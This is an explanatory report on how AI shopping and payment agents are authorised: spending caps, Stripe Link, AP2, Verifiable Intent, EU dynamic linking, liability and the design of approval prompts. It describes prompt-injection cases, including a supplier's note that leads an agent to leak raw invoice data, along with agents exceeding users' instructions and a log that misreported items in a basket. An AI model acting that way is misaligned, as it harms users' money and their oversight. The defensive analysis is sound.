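Percentage limits adjust to the size of a payment, but they can be too strict for very small payments and too loose for very large ones. With a 1% limit, the agent would have to ask about a 60-cent rise on a $50 purchase, even though asking cost $1.50 in the earlier example. The same limit would allow a $2,000 rise on a $200,000 payment. An absolute limit of $20 would require approval for the $2,000 rise but allow the $50 purchase to become 40% more expensive.

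A combination avoids both problems. The agent could ignore any rise of up to $1.50 and accept a larger one only up to 1% of the payment or $20, whichever is smaller. The allowance would then be $1.50 on the $50 purchase, $10 on a $1,000 payment and $20 on the $200,000 one.

Limiting the total cost is usually better than limiting each part of it. If an agent may accept an extra $5 on the price, $5 on shipping and $5 on tax, the total can rise by $15. A limit on the fee alone also misses a wider exchange-rate margin. A limit on the total works only if the instructions also fix what the money must buy or deliver. The Chicago owner's limit needed to specify that the supplier would receive €5,000, because otherwise the agent could stay under $5,600 by sending less.

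A cap on each transaction doesn't limit the number of transactions. Circle, which issues USDC, lets users of its agent wallets combine caps per transaction, day, week and month, and its documentation uses the figures 100, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 USDC. With only the per-transaction cap, a faulty agent could make payments of 100 USDC until the wallet was empty. With all four, it could lose 500 USDC on the first day and 2,000 by the fourth. It would then have to wait for the weekly cap to reset, and could reach the monthly cap on day 16 at the earliest. The daily and weekly caps don't lower the maximum monthly loss, but they give someone more time to notice the fault.

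Period limits do little about changed terms. If a user caps an agent's spending at 500 USDC per day and 100 per transaction, neither cap stops the agent from paying 90 for something the user expected to cost 40. These caps limit the damage an agent can do, but a limit on a particular price has to be much closer to that price.

### From approving each purchase to approving a budget

Current products range from approval of every purchase to budgets that an agent can spend without asking. Stripe, a payments company, launched a wallet for agents in April 2026 as part of Link, its service for storing cards and bank accounts. At launch, a person had to review every request, according to Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. Stripe planned to add spending limits later and let people choose when an agent could act without further approval. By October, about 200 agents were using Link, according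 to Konrad's *Data* (2026).

An agent starts by sending a "spend request" with an amount, a seller and a description of at least 100 characters. The customer has 30 minutes to respond. If they approve, the agent receives a card number or token that works for one purchase. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* also covers changed totals, which are common because some shops don't show shipping or tax until they have the card details. To spend more than the approved amount, the agent has to submit the new total and get the customer's approval again. If Link can't increase the amount, the original approval can still be used up to the original amount. If a shop tries to charge more than the customer approved, the agent has to make a new request.

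So each Link approval also acts as a limit. The agent can pay less than the approved amount without asking again, but it must ask before paying any more. This gives developers a reason to request slightly more than they expect to spend. For example, if an agent buying $120 shoes with $11 shipping requests $131, it will have to ask again if there is $8 of tax. Requesting $145 would avoid the second question, but the customer would then have approved $6 more than the purchase needed, and the approved amount alone wouldn't stop the agent from spending it.

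According to Link's help page, customers approve only the proposed amount and are responsible for what the agent buys, even if it accidentally buys something other than what it showed them. A limit on the amount would therefore let the agent buy a different pair of shoes at the same price.

It is unclear whether every purchase through Link still needs approval. As of early December 2026, Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* tells customers they can approve each amount or "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". But according to the help page, each purchase still requires a fingerprint, face scan or passkey, and Stripe's overview for developers, *Link Agent Wallet*, describes only approval of specific purchases. Budgets may be available for only some agents, or the documentation may be out of date.

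Link also caps spending per transaction, per day and per 30 days, but customers don't choose these caps as they would a budget. According to the help page, the spending limit can depend on the customer's purchases and the agent they use, and it can't be increased.

Other products let the user set a budget in advance. Base's *Use Spend Permissions* describes "spend permissions" on Base, a blockchain developed by the exchange Coinbase. The user signs once, and an app can then take money up to an allowance with no further prompts. The user must have a smart account, which is controlled by a program on the blockchain. The permission specifies the app, the token, the allowance, the period after which the allowance resets, and the start and end dates. An example in Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* sets an allowance of 10 USDC every seven days.

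Two details affect how much an agent can spend at once. Since the allowance resets at the end of each period, an agent could spend 10 USDC just before the reset and another 10 just after it. If a developer doesn't specify an amount when preparing a payment, Base's software takes the rest of the allowance.

A spend permission also has no field for a price or a minimum return. Coinbase recommends these permissions for trading bots as well as subscriptions, but the allowance only limits how much a bot can sell, not how little it can accept in return. A bot that swapped 10 USDC for a token worth $1 would be within its limit. The bot also needs a slippage tolerance, and a reference price if the quote itself might be bad.

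Other payment protocols record standing conditions in an open mandate, and firms can get a similar arrangement with cards. Mercury, a banking platform for businesses, introduced cards for AI agents in August 2026, and finance teams manage the agents' budgets alongside employees' budgets (Bacudo, 2026, *Mercury launches Spend with employee & agent cards*).

Budgets are more useful if people are willing to set them fairly high, which depends on whether they trust the limits to hold. Gong argues that the value of financial agents in general comes from widening the range of actions people can safely delegate, so limits make an agent more useful as well as safer.

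### Where to enforce the limit

The simplest place for a limit is the agent's instructions. Stripe's *Search products and complete payments with Universal Commerce Protocol*, a guide for developers of shopping agents, has the agent check the seller, items, quantity, currency and final total against what the buyer expects, with the instruction "Stop if anything differs." This covers far more than a spending cap, but it works only if the agent follows it. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's experiment, instructions alone blocked fewer unsafe actions than checks outside the model. A malicious web page might also mislead the agent into treating the new total as the expected one.

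A wallet provider can enforce limits on its own servers, where the agent can't override them. The wallets described in Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* have spending caps per session and per transaction, and the language model never receives the private keys that authorise payments. A weak procedure for changing the limits would undermine this protection. Circle emails the user a one-time code before it changes a limit, which is a sensible precaution unless the agent can read the user's email, as many personal assistants can.

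A contract on a blockchain can enforce a limit without relying on the provider's servers. Coinbase offers both blockchain-enforced and server-enforced limits. Its spend permissions run on the blockchain and work with any compatible account, but they cover only token spending on Ethereum-type networks. Its server policies can cover any type of transaction and also work on Solana, a different kind of blockchain, but they apply only to accounts in the developer's own Coinbase project.

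Banks and card issuers can reject a payment when the shop requests authorisation. Hill describes a Stripe service that lets businesses set permissions on each card they issue to an agent and run fraud checks during authorisation. But the final charge can come later. A merchant has up to seven days to collect a Link payment, and the help page tells customers whom to contact if they were charged more than they approved, so some overcharges may get through.

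| Where the limit is | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Anything the agent can read, including the items and refund terms | The agent may misunderstand or ignore it |
| The wallet provider's servers | Amounts, recipients and types of transaction | Anyone who can change the settings can remove it |
| A contract on the blockchain | Tokens, amounts, periods and the minimum return on a trade | It can't check anything outside the blockchain, such as whether goods arrive |
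| The bank or card issuer | The merchant and the total | It usually can't see what is in the basket |

The checks that are hardest for an agent to evade also tend to be based on the least information. A card issuer can reliably stop a $200 payment when the cap is $150, but it can't tell that a $140 ticket is non-refundable. It therefore makes sense to enforce the maximum loss through the wallet, contract or card, and to use separate software to compare finer terms, such as refundability, before the order goes out.

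Enforcement also matters because a user may not get the money back. The law firm Goodwin wrote in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (June 2026) that Regulation E presumes a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent payment credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Goodwin considers this question largely settled between consumers and banks, but Klungness and colleagues consider it unresolved. If Goodwin is right, a user whose agent ignored a written $100 limit may have no claim against the bank, while a wallet that enforced the limit would have blocked the payment.

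According to Goodwin, Visa's rules now require companies that provide agent payments to apply controls that match what the user delegated. Goodwin advises these companies to define amounts, merchants and timing precisely, and to add an approval checkpoint for unusual merchants or amounts and for new payment methods.

Even precise limits leave things out. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's specifications, but with only an hour to clear customs and check in bags again. The user hadn't thought to set a minimum connection time. They could add that limit for the next trip, but the next unsuitable ticket may have a different problem. Goodwin thinks having the user review the terms before each purchase would reduce the risk more effectively but make the product less attractive.

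## What ties an approval to the terms the user saw?

Reviewing a purchase protects the user only if the agent submits the terms the user reviewed. If the approval is a bare "yes", software could attach it to a larger amount or another seller. An EU rule and several new technical standards address this by building the terms into the approval, so the approval becomes invalid if the terms change.

### Dynamic linking

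The EU's dynamic linking rule applies when a bank or other payment provider asks a customer to authenticate an online payment, for instance with a fingerprint in a banking app. Under *Article 5 Dynamic linking* of Regulation (EU) 2018/389, the provider must show the customer the amount and the payee, and generate an authentication code specific to both. Any change to either makes the code invalid. The provider must also protect the displayed details from tampering; otherwise, malware could show the customer one amount and obtain a code for another.

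As worded, the dynamic linking rule is stricter than an approval in Stripe's Link, because "any change" includes a discount. If a customer approves €50 and the shop then takes €5 off, the code no longer matches the amount, even though few customers would object.

Sometimes nobody knows the final amount in advance. A hotel may ask to block €300 on a guest's card at check-in. The code is then specific to the blocked sum, which in practice is a ceiling. The hotel can charge €260 at the end of the stay but needs a new approval for €340. A block would also work when an agent doesn't yet have the shipping cost or tax.

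A firm that pays 40 suppliers at once can approve the whole batch with one code, which must be specific to the total and to the payees. The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* explains that the payer must be able to check the list of payees, and that the provider must link the code to every payee on it. Neither this rule nor the EBA's explanation mentions the amount for each payee. If an agent moved €1,000 from one supplier's payment to another's, the total and the list would stay the same, so the code might still be valid.

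The table tests the rule's wording against other changes.

| Change after approval | Does it void the approval? |
|---|---|
| The shop adds €7 for shipping | Yes, because the amount changes |
| The agent switches to another seller | Yes, because the payee changes |
| The payer's bank raises a fee that it charges separately | No |
| The exchange rate worsens on a payment fixed in the seller's currency | Probably not, although the payer pays more |
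| The money goes through a different chain of banks | No |
| Delivery takes two days longer | No |
| The purchase becomes non-refundable | No |
| The shop substitutes another item at the same price | No |

Dynamic linking therefore protects well against a fraudster who inflates or redirects a payment, but it does little if the deal gets worse while the price stays the same.

### What lawmakers and regulators have said about agents

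The EU is replacing the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation (PSR). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on both by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). As of early November, neither was law because the European Parliament still had to vote. The chair of its economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unamended.

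Under the Council's text, a customer would have to authenticate a purchase that an agent makes while they are away, unless an exemption applies, such as one for small payments. Merchants can collect some payments, such as monthly subscriptions, without the customer authenticating each one. But Berryman (2026) points out in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request is not one of these merchant-initiated payments. The customer could still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself, but that is little use to an agent that compares many sellers.

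The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework that covers agents' identity, the authority users delegate to them, and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The FCA followed this with guidance in November. It is mainly concerned with agents that move money, borrow or invest rather than only provide information, and it expects firms to work out which of these activities need its authorisation (Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). In the US, the Federal Reserve's Christopher Waller said in September that AI shopping changes what banks need to authenticate (PYMNTS (2026), *Fed’s Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate*).

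### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. It ties an approval to the whole order as well as to the amount and payee. The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and places the order.
- The merchant supplies the final order, called a checkout, and is responsible for its prices.
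- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for approved purchases.
- The merchant payment processor handles the payment on the merchant's side.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user gives consent.

One company can play several of these roles. The shopping agent will normally run on a language model, but the trusted surface must not, and ordinary code must carry out all the checks. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which malicious text takes control of a model, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. An agent that controlled the consent screen could display $97 and obtain a signature for $970.

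The trusted surface can still be part of the shopping agent's own app. The app's provider may then sign the approval with its own key once the user has agreed, and the merchant has to trust that the user did agree. Alternatively, the user can sign with a key that belongs to a digital credential, such as one from their bank. This is better evidence because the merchant doesn't have to rely on the company that built the agent.

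AP2 splits each approval into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers what the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and the card network, if there is one. Each mandate can be closed, authorizing one exact transaction, or open, setting conditions.

### When the user is present

If the user is there to approve the final order, both mandates are closed from the start:

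1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a checkout with its digital signature.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface displays them. The user approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token that can pay for this order.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with its latest checkout, and the payment processor checks the payment mandate. Each then returns a signed receipt.

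Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. A hash is a short string that software computes from a document, and changing even one character of the document produces a different hash. So if the merchant issues a new checkout after the user has approved, the old mandates won't match it.

This protects more terms than dynamic linking does. One of AP2's sample checkouts, for a $199 pair of sneakers, includes standard shipping and 30-day returns. If the merchant cut the return period to 14 days and issued a new checkout, the old approval would fail even if the price stayed the same. But AP2 doesn't specify what a checkout has to contain, so an approval doesn't protect terms the merchant leaves out. It also doesn't normally protect the payer's bank fees or exchange rate, which aren't part of the merchant's offer.

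The hash may also cover terms that the user never saw. AP2's sample data for a confirmation screen includes the merchant, item, quantity, price and total, but no return policy. A valid mandate proves that the user approved an order with certain return terms attached, but the user may not have known what they were.

### When the user is away

An open mandate lets the agent buy something later without the user. The agent first tells the user how it understands the task, and the user confirms the conditions on the trusted surface. The checkout mandate can limit the merchants and items. The payment mandate can limit the payees, payment methods, dates and amount, and set a budget for repeated purchases.

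Open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that a thief who copied one could not use it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to finish. Its sample mandates last an hour.

When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. The merchant checks the items against the user's conditions, and the credential provider checks the amount. If either one's software doesn't recognise a condition, it must treat that condition as failed. The agent may not reuse a mandate for another order until it has a receipt showing that the first order was rejected. Otherwise it could use one approval to buy the same shoes from two shops.

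The merchant can also ask the user to approve a purchase directly, for example if the request doesn't name a specific product and the merchant isn't sure that its offer fits. It returns an "unresolved_constraint" error, and the user can then review the exact checkout and approve it. The credential provider can do the same. An "invalid_mandate" error means that the mandate doesn't authorise the purchase, and it ends the attempt.

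### The Universal Commerce Protocol's checks

AP2 covers the approval but leaves the rest of the shopping process to other standards. One of these, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), defines the messages that agents and shops exchange about an order. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the two standards work together only if both the shop and the agent's platform support the extension. Once they agree to use it, neither can go back to an ordinary checkout for that order.

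The shop signs each version of the checkout, and the platform must verify this signature before showing the checkout to the user. When the agent places the order, the shop compares the checkout inside the user's mandate with the current one. The ID, totals and items must all match.

In the documentation's example, two widgets cost $25 each and the tax is $4, for a total of $54. If the tax rose to $5 after the user had signed, the total would be $55 and the $54 mandate would no longer match. The error code for a mandate that belongs to a different checkout is "mandate_scope_mismatch". A new return policy would not change the ID, totals or items, so the shop would need AP2's hash check to detect the change.

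A shop can also give a checkout the status "requires_escalation", and must then provide a link where the user can take over and continue the checkout outside the agent. However, the extension doesn't specify that a mismatch leads to this status. A shop might only return the error, and the agent would then have to fetch the new checkout and ask for another approval.

A UCP checkout lasts six hours by default, much longer than the thirty-minute quote in the Chicago example. An owner who came back after two hours could still approve the checkout at the original price, unless the shop had changed that price.

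### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard introduced a similar standard, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. It developed the standard with Google and designed it to be compatible with AP2 and UCP (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*).

Mastercard's draft *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a chain of up to three signed records. The first identifies the user and their card, and lasts about a year. In the second, the user approves either a final order or a set of conditions. If the user set conditions, the agent signs a third record when it makes the purchase.

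The user's approval of a final order expires after about 15 minutes, and the agent's signature after about five. Conditions last between 24 hours and 30 days, and a price limit can become too high in that time. For example, if the usual price of a $100 item falls to $70 after two weeks, an agent that pays $99 is still within its mandate.

The conditions are much like AP2's. They cover the merchants and items at checkout, and the payees, amounts, budgets and frequency of payments. Software checks terms such as the amount and the merchant when the agent makes the purchase, but descriptions such as brand, colour and size are only informational. A user who asks for blue shoes in size 9 is therefore better protected if the mandate identifies the product by its code.

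### Are these standards in use?

Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The alliance announced in April 2026 that it would use them as starting points for its own specifications (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group responsible for payments, according to Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive. The group is still developing the specifications, which may differ from AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

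There is little evidence so far that Verifiable Intent is widely used. In March, Mastercard said it would add it to its Agent Pay service "in the coming months". The announcement also quotes support from companies such as Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay, but this doesn't show that their customers use it.

As of October, merchants, card issuers and networks did not routinely share information about what a consumer had authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework that would give them access to this information. Participants at a banking conference were still discussing the problem in November. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’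 Instructions* (2026).

Agents may be spreading faster than the standards. According to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), Meta said in October that 10 million people in the US had downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days and that purchases through it averaged over $200. These figures don't show how many of the purchases, if any, came with a signed mandate.

### "Buy these shoes under $100"

AP2 gives "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100" as an example of a task for an open mandate. Suppose the agent finds the shoes for $97 plus $7 shipping, for a total of $104. Whether the purchase goes through depends on whether the mandate limits the price of the shoes or the total.

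| What the user signed | What happens to the $104 order |
|---|---|
| A total under $100 | It fails, and may return to the user |
| A total of up to $110 | It passes |
| A shoe price under $100, in a custom condition that the merchant supports | It passes |
| The same custom condition, but the merchant doesn't support it | It fails, and the merchant can call the user back |
| No limit on the amount | It passes |
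| The exact $104 checkout | It passes, unless the merchant changes the checkout first |

AP2's standard amount limit applies to the final payment, so a limit of $99.99 rules out the $104 order. The specification is less clear about what happens next. The credential provider could end the attempt by returning "invalid_mandate", because the mandate doesn't authorise $104. It could also return "unresolved_constraint", because the order doesn't meet the conditions, and the user could then approve $104 directly. Two wallets might therefore treat the same order differently. The user would probably prefer the second response, since they may well be willing to pay another $4.

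If the user meant the price of the shoes alone, AP2 has no standard way to express that, because its condition for items has fields for product codes and quantities but not for prices. The agent could raise the limit on the total to $110 to allow for shipping, but then it could also buy the shoes for $109 with free shipping, which the user didn't want.

AP2 does allow developers to define new conditions, including one for the price of an item. The $97 shoes would meet that condition, but they would also meet it with $40 shipping, so the mandate would need a limit on the total as well. A merchant whose software didn't recognise the condition would have to reject the order or bring the user back.

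Amount limits are optional in AP2. Without one, an agent could buy shoes for $150 and pass every check, even though the user had said "under $100" in the conversation. Developers can also set the wrong limit by mistake, because the specification defines the maximum in cents but one of its examples gives it as 100.50, apparently in dollars. A developer who followed that example and entered 100 to mean $100 would set a limit of $1.

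The simplest approach would be to settle the price limit's meaning when the user signs. The trusted surface could display "no more than $99.99, including shipping and tax", and a user who meant the price of the shoes alone could correct it before the agent started searching.

Under AP2, if the user is present and approves the $104 checkout, the approval covers only that order. If shipping then rises to $9, the merchant issues a new checkout for $106, and the user has to approve again. Dynamic linking would also require a new approval, because the amount has changed. If the merchant instead kept the total at $104 but switched to slower shipping, AP2 would require a new approval, provided the checkout included the shipping terms, but dynamic linking would not.

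### Who bears the loss in the US?

A signed mandate is evidence of what the user approved, but it doesn't determine who pays when something goes wrong. AP2 and Verifiable Intent both leave dispute handling outside their specifications.

In the US, the answer depends partly on the type of payment. If Goodwin is right about Regulation E, a mandate adds little to a claim against the bank over a consumer bank transfer.

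Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Cardholders can also dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. Like other chargebacks, this helps more when the shoes are wrong than when they are right but cost $104, more than the user approved.

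Businesses have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The Chicago owner could be liable for a transfer on terms they never approved if the agent completed the bank's procedure.

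The law is least settled on disputes between a user and the company that provides the agent. No statute resolves them, so a court would look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In the shoe case, the company could cite the signed limit of $110, and the user could cite a message with the words "under $100". Goodwin advises providers to record what the user reviewed, when, and under what conditions, and warns that a checkbox or voice prompt is not enough. A provider that follows Visa's or Mastercard's rules probably avoids the network's penalties, but users can still bring claims against it.

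### Who bears the loss in the EU?

European law puts more of the burden on the payment provider. Under PSD2, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider must prove that the customer authenticated it. A record that someone used the card or app does not necessarily prove that the customer agreed. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the provider didn't require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. A code tied to the exact amount and payee is therefore valuable evidence for the provider, though not conclusive.

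PSD2 also has a refund right that could matter for open mandates. If a customer authorises a seller-initiated payment, including a card payment, without specifying the exact amount, they have eight weeks to request a refund if the seller took more than the customer could reasonably have expected. A user who signed a limit of €110 could hardly call a charge of €104 unexpected, but one who asked for shoes under €100 and then signed a mandate with no limit would have a better argument.

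PSD2 dates from 2015 and has no provisions on AI agents. It leaves open whether a user who signs conditions in advance has consented to everything an agent later buys within them, and whether a purchase outside the conditions counts as unauthorised if the agent used valid credentials.

Fraud makes these questions harder. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British research institute RUSI, asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent into paying, and argues that regulation has not caught up. A mandate limited to a few trusted sellers would block many of these payments. But if the mandate allows any seller and a fake shop charges less than the limit, the signed record will show a purchase that met all the user's conditions.

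## How should a prompt show what has changed?

When the terms no longer match what the user approved, the user has to decide again, perhaps hours later and on a small screen. If the prompt shows only the new terms, the user has to remember the old ones. A change view avoids this by showing the approved terms beside the new ones.

The owner of the Chicago firm in the earlier example approved a $5,567 payment at 1:15 pm on Monday, but the quote had expired at 11:45 am. Suppose the cheapest offer is now the second provider's, at $1.112 per euro plus a $21 fee. The total would be $5,581, and the money would go through a different chain of banks.

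### Two prompts for the same payment

A poor prompt might read:

> Route updated. New fee: $21. Continue?
>
> **Confirm** | **Cancel**

All of this is accurate, but the owner can't tell that the fee used to be $12, that the exchange rate has also worsened, or that the money will arrive a day later. The owner also can't tell whether "Cancel" means refusing the new terms or giving up on the invoice.

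A change view could look like this:

> **Payment to your supplier in Lyon: the price you approved has expired**
>
> **You asked (Monday, 11:00 am):** "Pay the €5,000 invoice by Friday, as cheaply as you can."
>
> | | You approved | Now proposed | Change |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Supplier receives | €5,000 | €5,000 | None |
> | Exchange rate | $1.111 per euro | $1.112 per euro | +$5 |
> | Fee | $12 | $21 | +$9 |
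> | **You pay in total** | **$5,567** | **$5,581** | **+$14 (+0.25%)** |
> | Money arrives | Wednesday | Thursday | One day later |
> | Who handles the money | Provider A | Provider B and a partner bank | Different firms |
> | Cancelling | Possible until 6 pm today | Not possible once sent | You lose this right |
>
> **Why:** Provider A's quote expired at 11:45 am, before you approved it. Provider A now charges $5,587.
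>
> **Your choices:**
> - Pay $5,581 through Provider B. The money arrives on Thursday.
> - Pay $5,587 through Provider A. The money arrives on Wednesday, and you can cancel until 6 pm today.
> - Don't pay yet. The price may rise or fall. To arrive by Friday, the money must leave by Wednesday.
>
> **These prices expire at 1:45 pm.** If you don't answer, no money will leave your account, and you'll get new prices at 9 am tomorrow.
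>
> *See the full route and all quotes*

The agent proposed Provider B because the owner had asked for the cheapest option. But many people would pay another $6 for Provider A, which would deliver the money a day sooner and let the owner cancel. The poor prompt omits this option.

### What each part is for

The prompt quotes the owner's instruction word for word so that the owner can judge the new terms against it. An agent's paraphrase might leave out "by Friday", and a later arrival date would then look harmless.

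Ordinary code should copy the figures directly from the providers' quotes, rather than taking them from the agent's description. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order food. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the basket, but the basket contained only two.

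The prompt should show the change in the total both in money and as a percentage of the total. A $14 rise matters more on a $50 purchase than on a $5,567 payment. On the $5,567 payment, the fee rose by 75% and the total by 0.25%, so a developer who displayed only one of these percentages could make the same change look alarming or trivial.

Knowing the cause of a change helps the owner decide whether to wait. A blockchain fee that has risen because the network is busy may fall again in an hour, but if a provider has raised its prices, waiting may achieve nothing. If the agent doesn't know the cause, it should say so in the prompt, because a plausible guess could mislead the owner.

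The expiry time and what happens if the user doesn't answer belong next to the buttons, where people will see them. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 cryptocurrency wallet users about what they check before signing. Most checked the amount (78%) and the recipient (71%), but few checked the network fee or the expiry time.

A change view draws attention to the difference between two offers, so it can make a bad offer look acceptable if the first one was equally bad. At a market rate of $1.10, €5,000 is worth $5,500. The owner had therefore already agreed to pay $67 above market value, and the new offer raises that to $81. A gap of this size can stay in the details, but if the new terms are far worse than the reference price, the prompt should show the gap at the top, even if nothing has changed since the first approval.

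### Fees that appear late

The prompt also gives the full cost of each alternative, including fees. The best evidence for this comes from StubHub, a ticket resale website. In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed an experiment that the company ran on several million visitors in August 2015. Half of its US visitors saw prices that included all fees from the start, while the other half saw the fee, about 15% of the ticket price, only at checkout.

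Visitors who saw the fee late were 14% more likely to buy and spent about 21% more, according to a summary of the results by Blake and colleagues. At least 28% of the extra revenue came from people choosing more expensive tickets. For example, a buyer willing to pay $100 in total might pick a ticket listed at $100 and find at checkout that it costs $115. The buyer could go back with one click and choose a ticket listed at $87, or about $100 with the fee, but many buyers didn't.

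Buyers who saw the fee late went back to look at other tickets more often than those who saw the full price from the start, so carelessness alone doesn't explain why they spent more. The listings still left out the fee, which made the tickets hard to compare. Experienced users also spent more when they saw the fee late, though the effect was smaller.

Revealing a fee late in a purchase doesn't always increase spending. Blake and colleagues discuss a study of a German cinema that revealed its surcharge for 3D films only at checkout. More people started to buy a ticket, but more also gave up when they saw the surcharge, and total sales stayed about the same.

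Users whose agent reports a higher price just before payment are in much the same position as the StubHub buyers at checkout. They have already made a choice, and reopening it takes effort, so some will accept terms they would have turned down at the start. Their approval at that point is weak evidence that they are happy with the new price. The prompt should make the alternatives as easy to select as the proposed payment, without requiring users to start the task again.

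Blake and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which students reacted less to surcharges shown as percentages than to those shown in dollars. This is a reason for a prompt to put the dollar amount first.

### Showing a change of route

A prompt should first show what the route costs, when the money will arrive, who holds it on the way, and whether the user can cancel or get a refund. Most users can judge a route by these consequences but not by the names of the banks or pools in it. The prompt should offer the full path on request, for users who want to check a particular bank or exchange.

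The table applies this to four changes of route.

| Change of route | What the user should see |
|---|---|
| A bank payment goes through another intermediary bank | "Arrives Thursday instead of Wednesday. The bank may deduct up to €15, so your supplier may receive €4,985." |
| A stablecoin transfer replaces a bank transfer | "Arrives today. Your money will be in a digital dollar token on the way, and its value could fall. You can't reverse the transfer." |
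| An instant bank transfer replaces a card payment to a shop | "Same price. You can't dispute the charge through your card issuer if the goods don't arrive." |
| An aggregator splits a trade among three approved pools instead of two, with the same minimum return and fee | Nothing, though the record should include the new route |

A prompt does not need to show a route change that meets three conditions. First, the cost, the arrival time, the user's rights and the amount received must all be at least as good as before. Second, the user must have already accepted every firm or program that handles the money, either directly or as part of a list. Third, the user must not have asked for a particular route. A cheaper but slower route fails the first condition unless a limit set in advance allows it.

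When a solver fills a trade, the prompt should give the minimum return and explain that the solver will choose the route. Showing a likely route would wrongly suggest that someone has committed to it.

Some evidence suggests the path shouldn't come first. In one study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's completed work and asked whether the agent's answer was right. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks weren't evenly divided among the summaries, so part of this gap may come from some tasks being harder.

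Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable. A diagram of four well-known banks could likewise make a payment look reasonable, even if one of them was about to deduct €15.

### Do fuller prompts lead to better decisions?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four approval prompts of increasing detail for actions that look harmless by themselves. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

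The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each prompt to 20 of them. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about unsafe ones, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Prompt | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
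| Exact action | The exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The exact action, the user's original rule and every earlier step in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence view | The same facts as the log, organised around the combined effect of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The consequence view first quotes the user's rule, then shows the exact action and a short statement of its effect, for instance that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Links lead to the events behind the statement. The prompt doesn't label the action as a violation, so the user still has to decide whether it breaks the rule.

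Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when the researchers reorganised the same facts into the consequence view. After adjustment for differences such as task type, the second drop was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The consequence view may therefore have been no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, but it did seem to save about five seconds per decision.

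For changed payments, this evidence supports including the original instruction and the exact terms more strongly than it supports any particular layout. It is also indirect, since the tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, and many of the violations depended on earlier steps. Comparing a $12 fee with a $21 one is much easier than tracing the contents of a file through 12 steps. A side-by-side table of payment changes might help less than the consequence view did, because users have less to work out, or it might help more, because they would actually read it.

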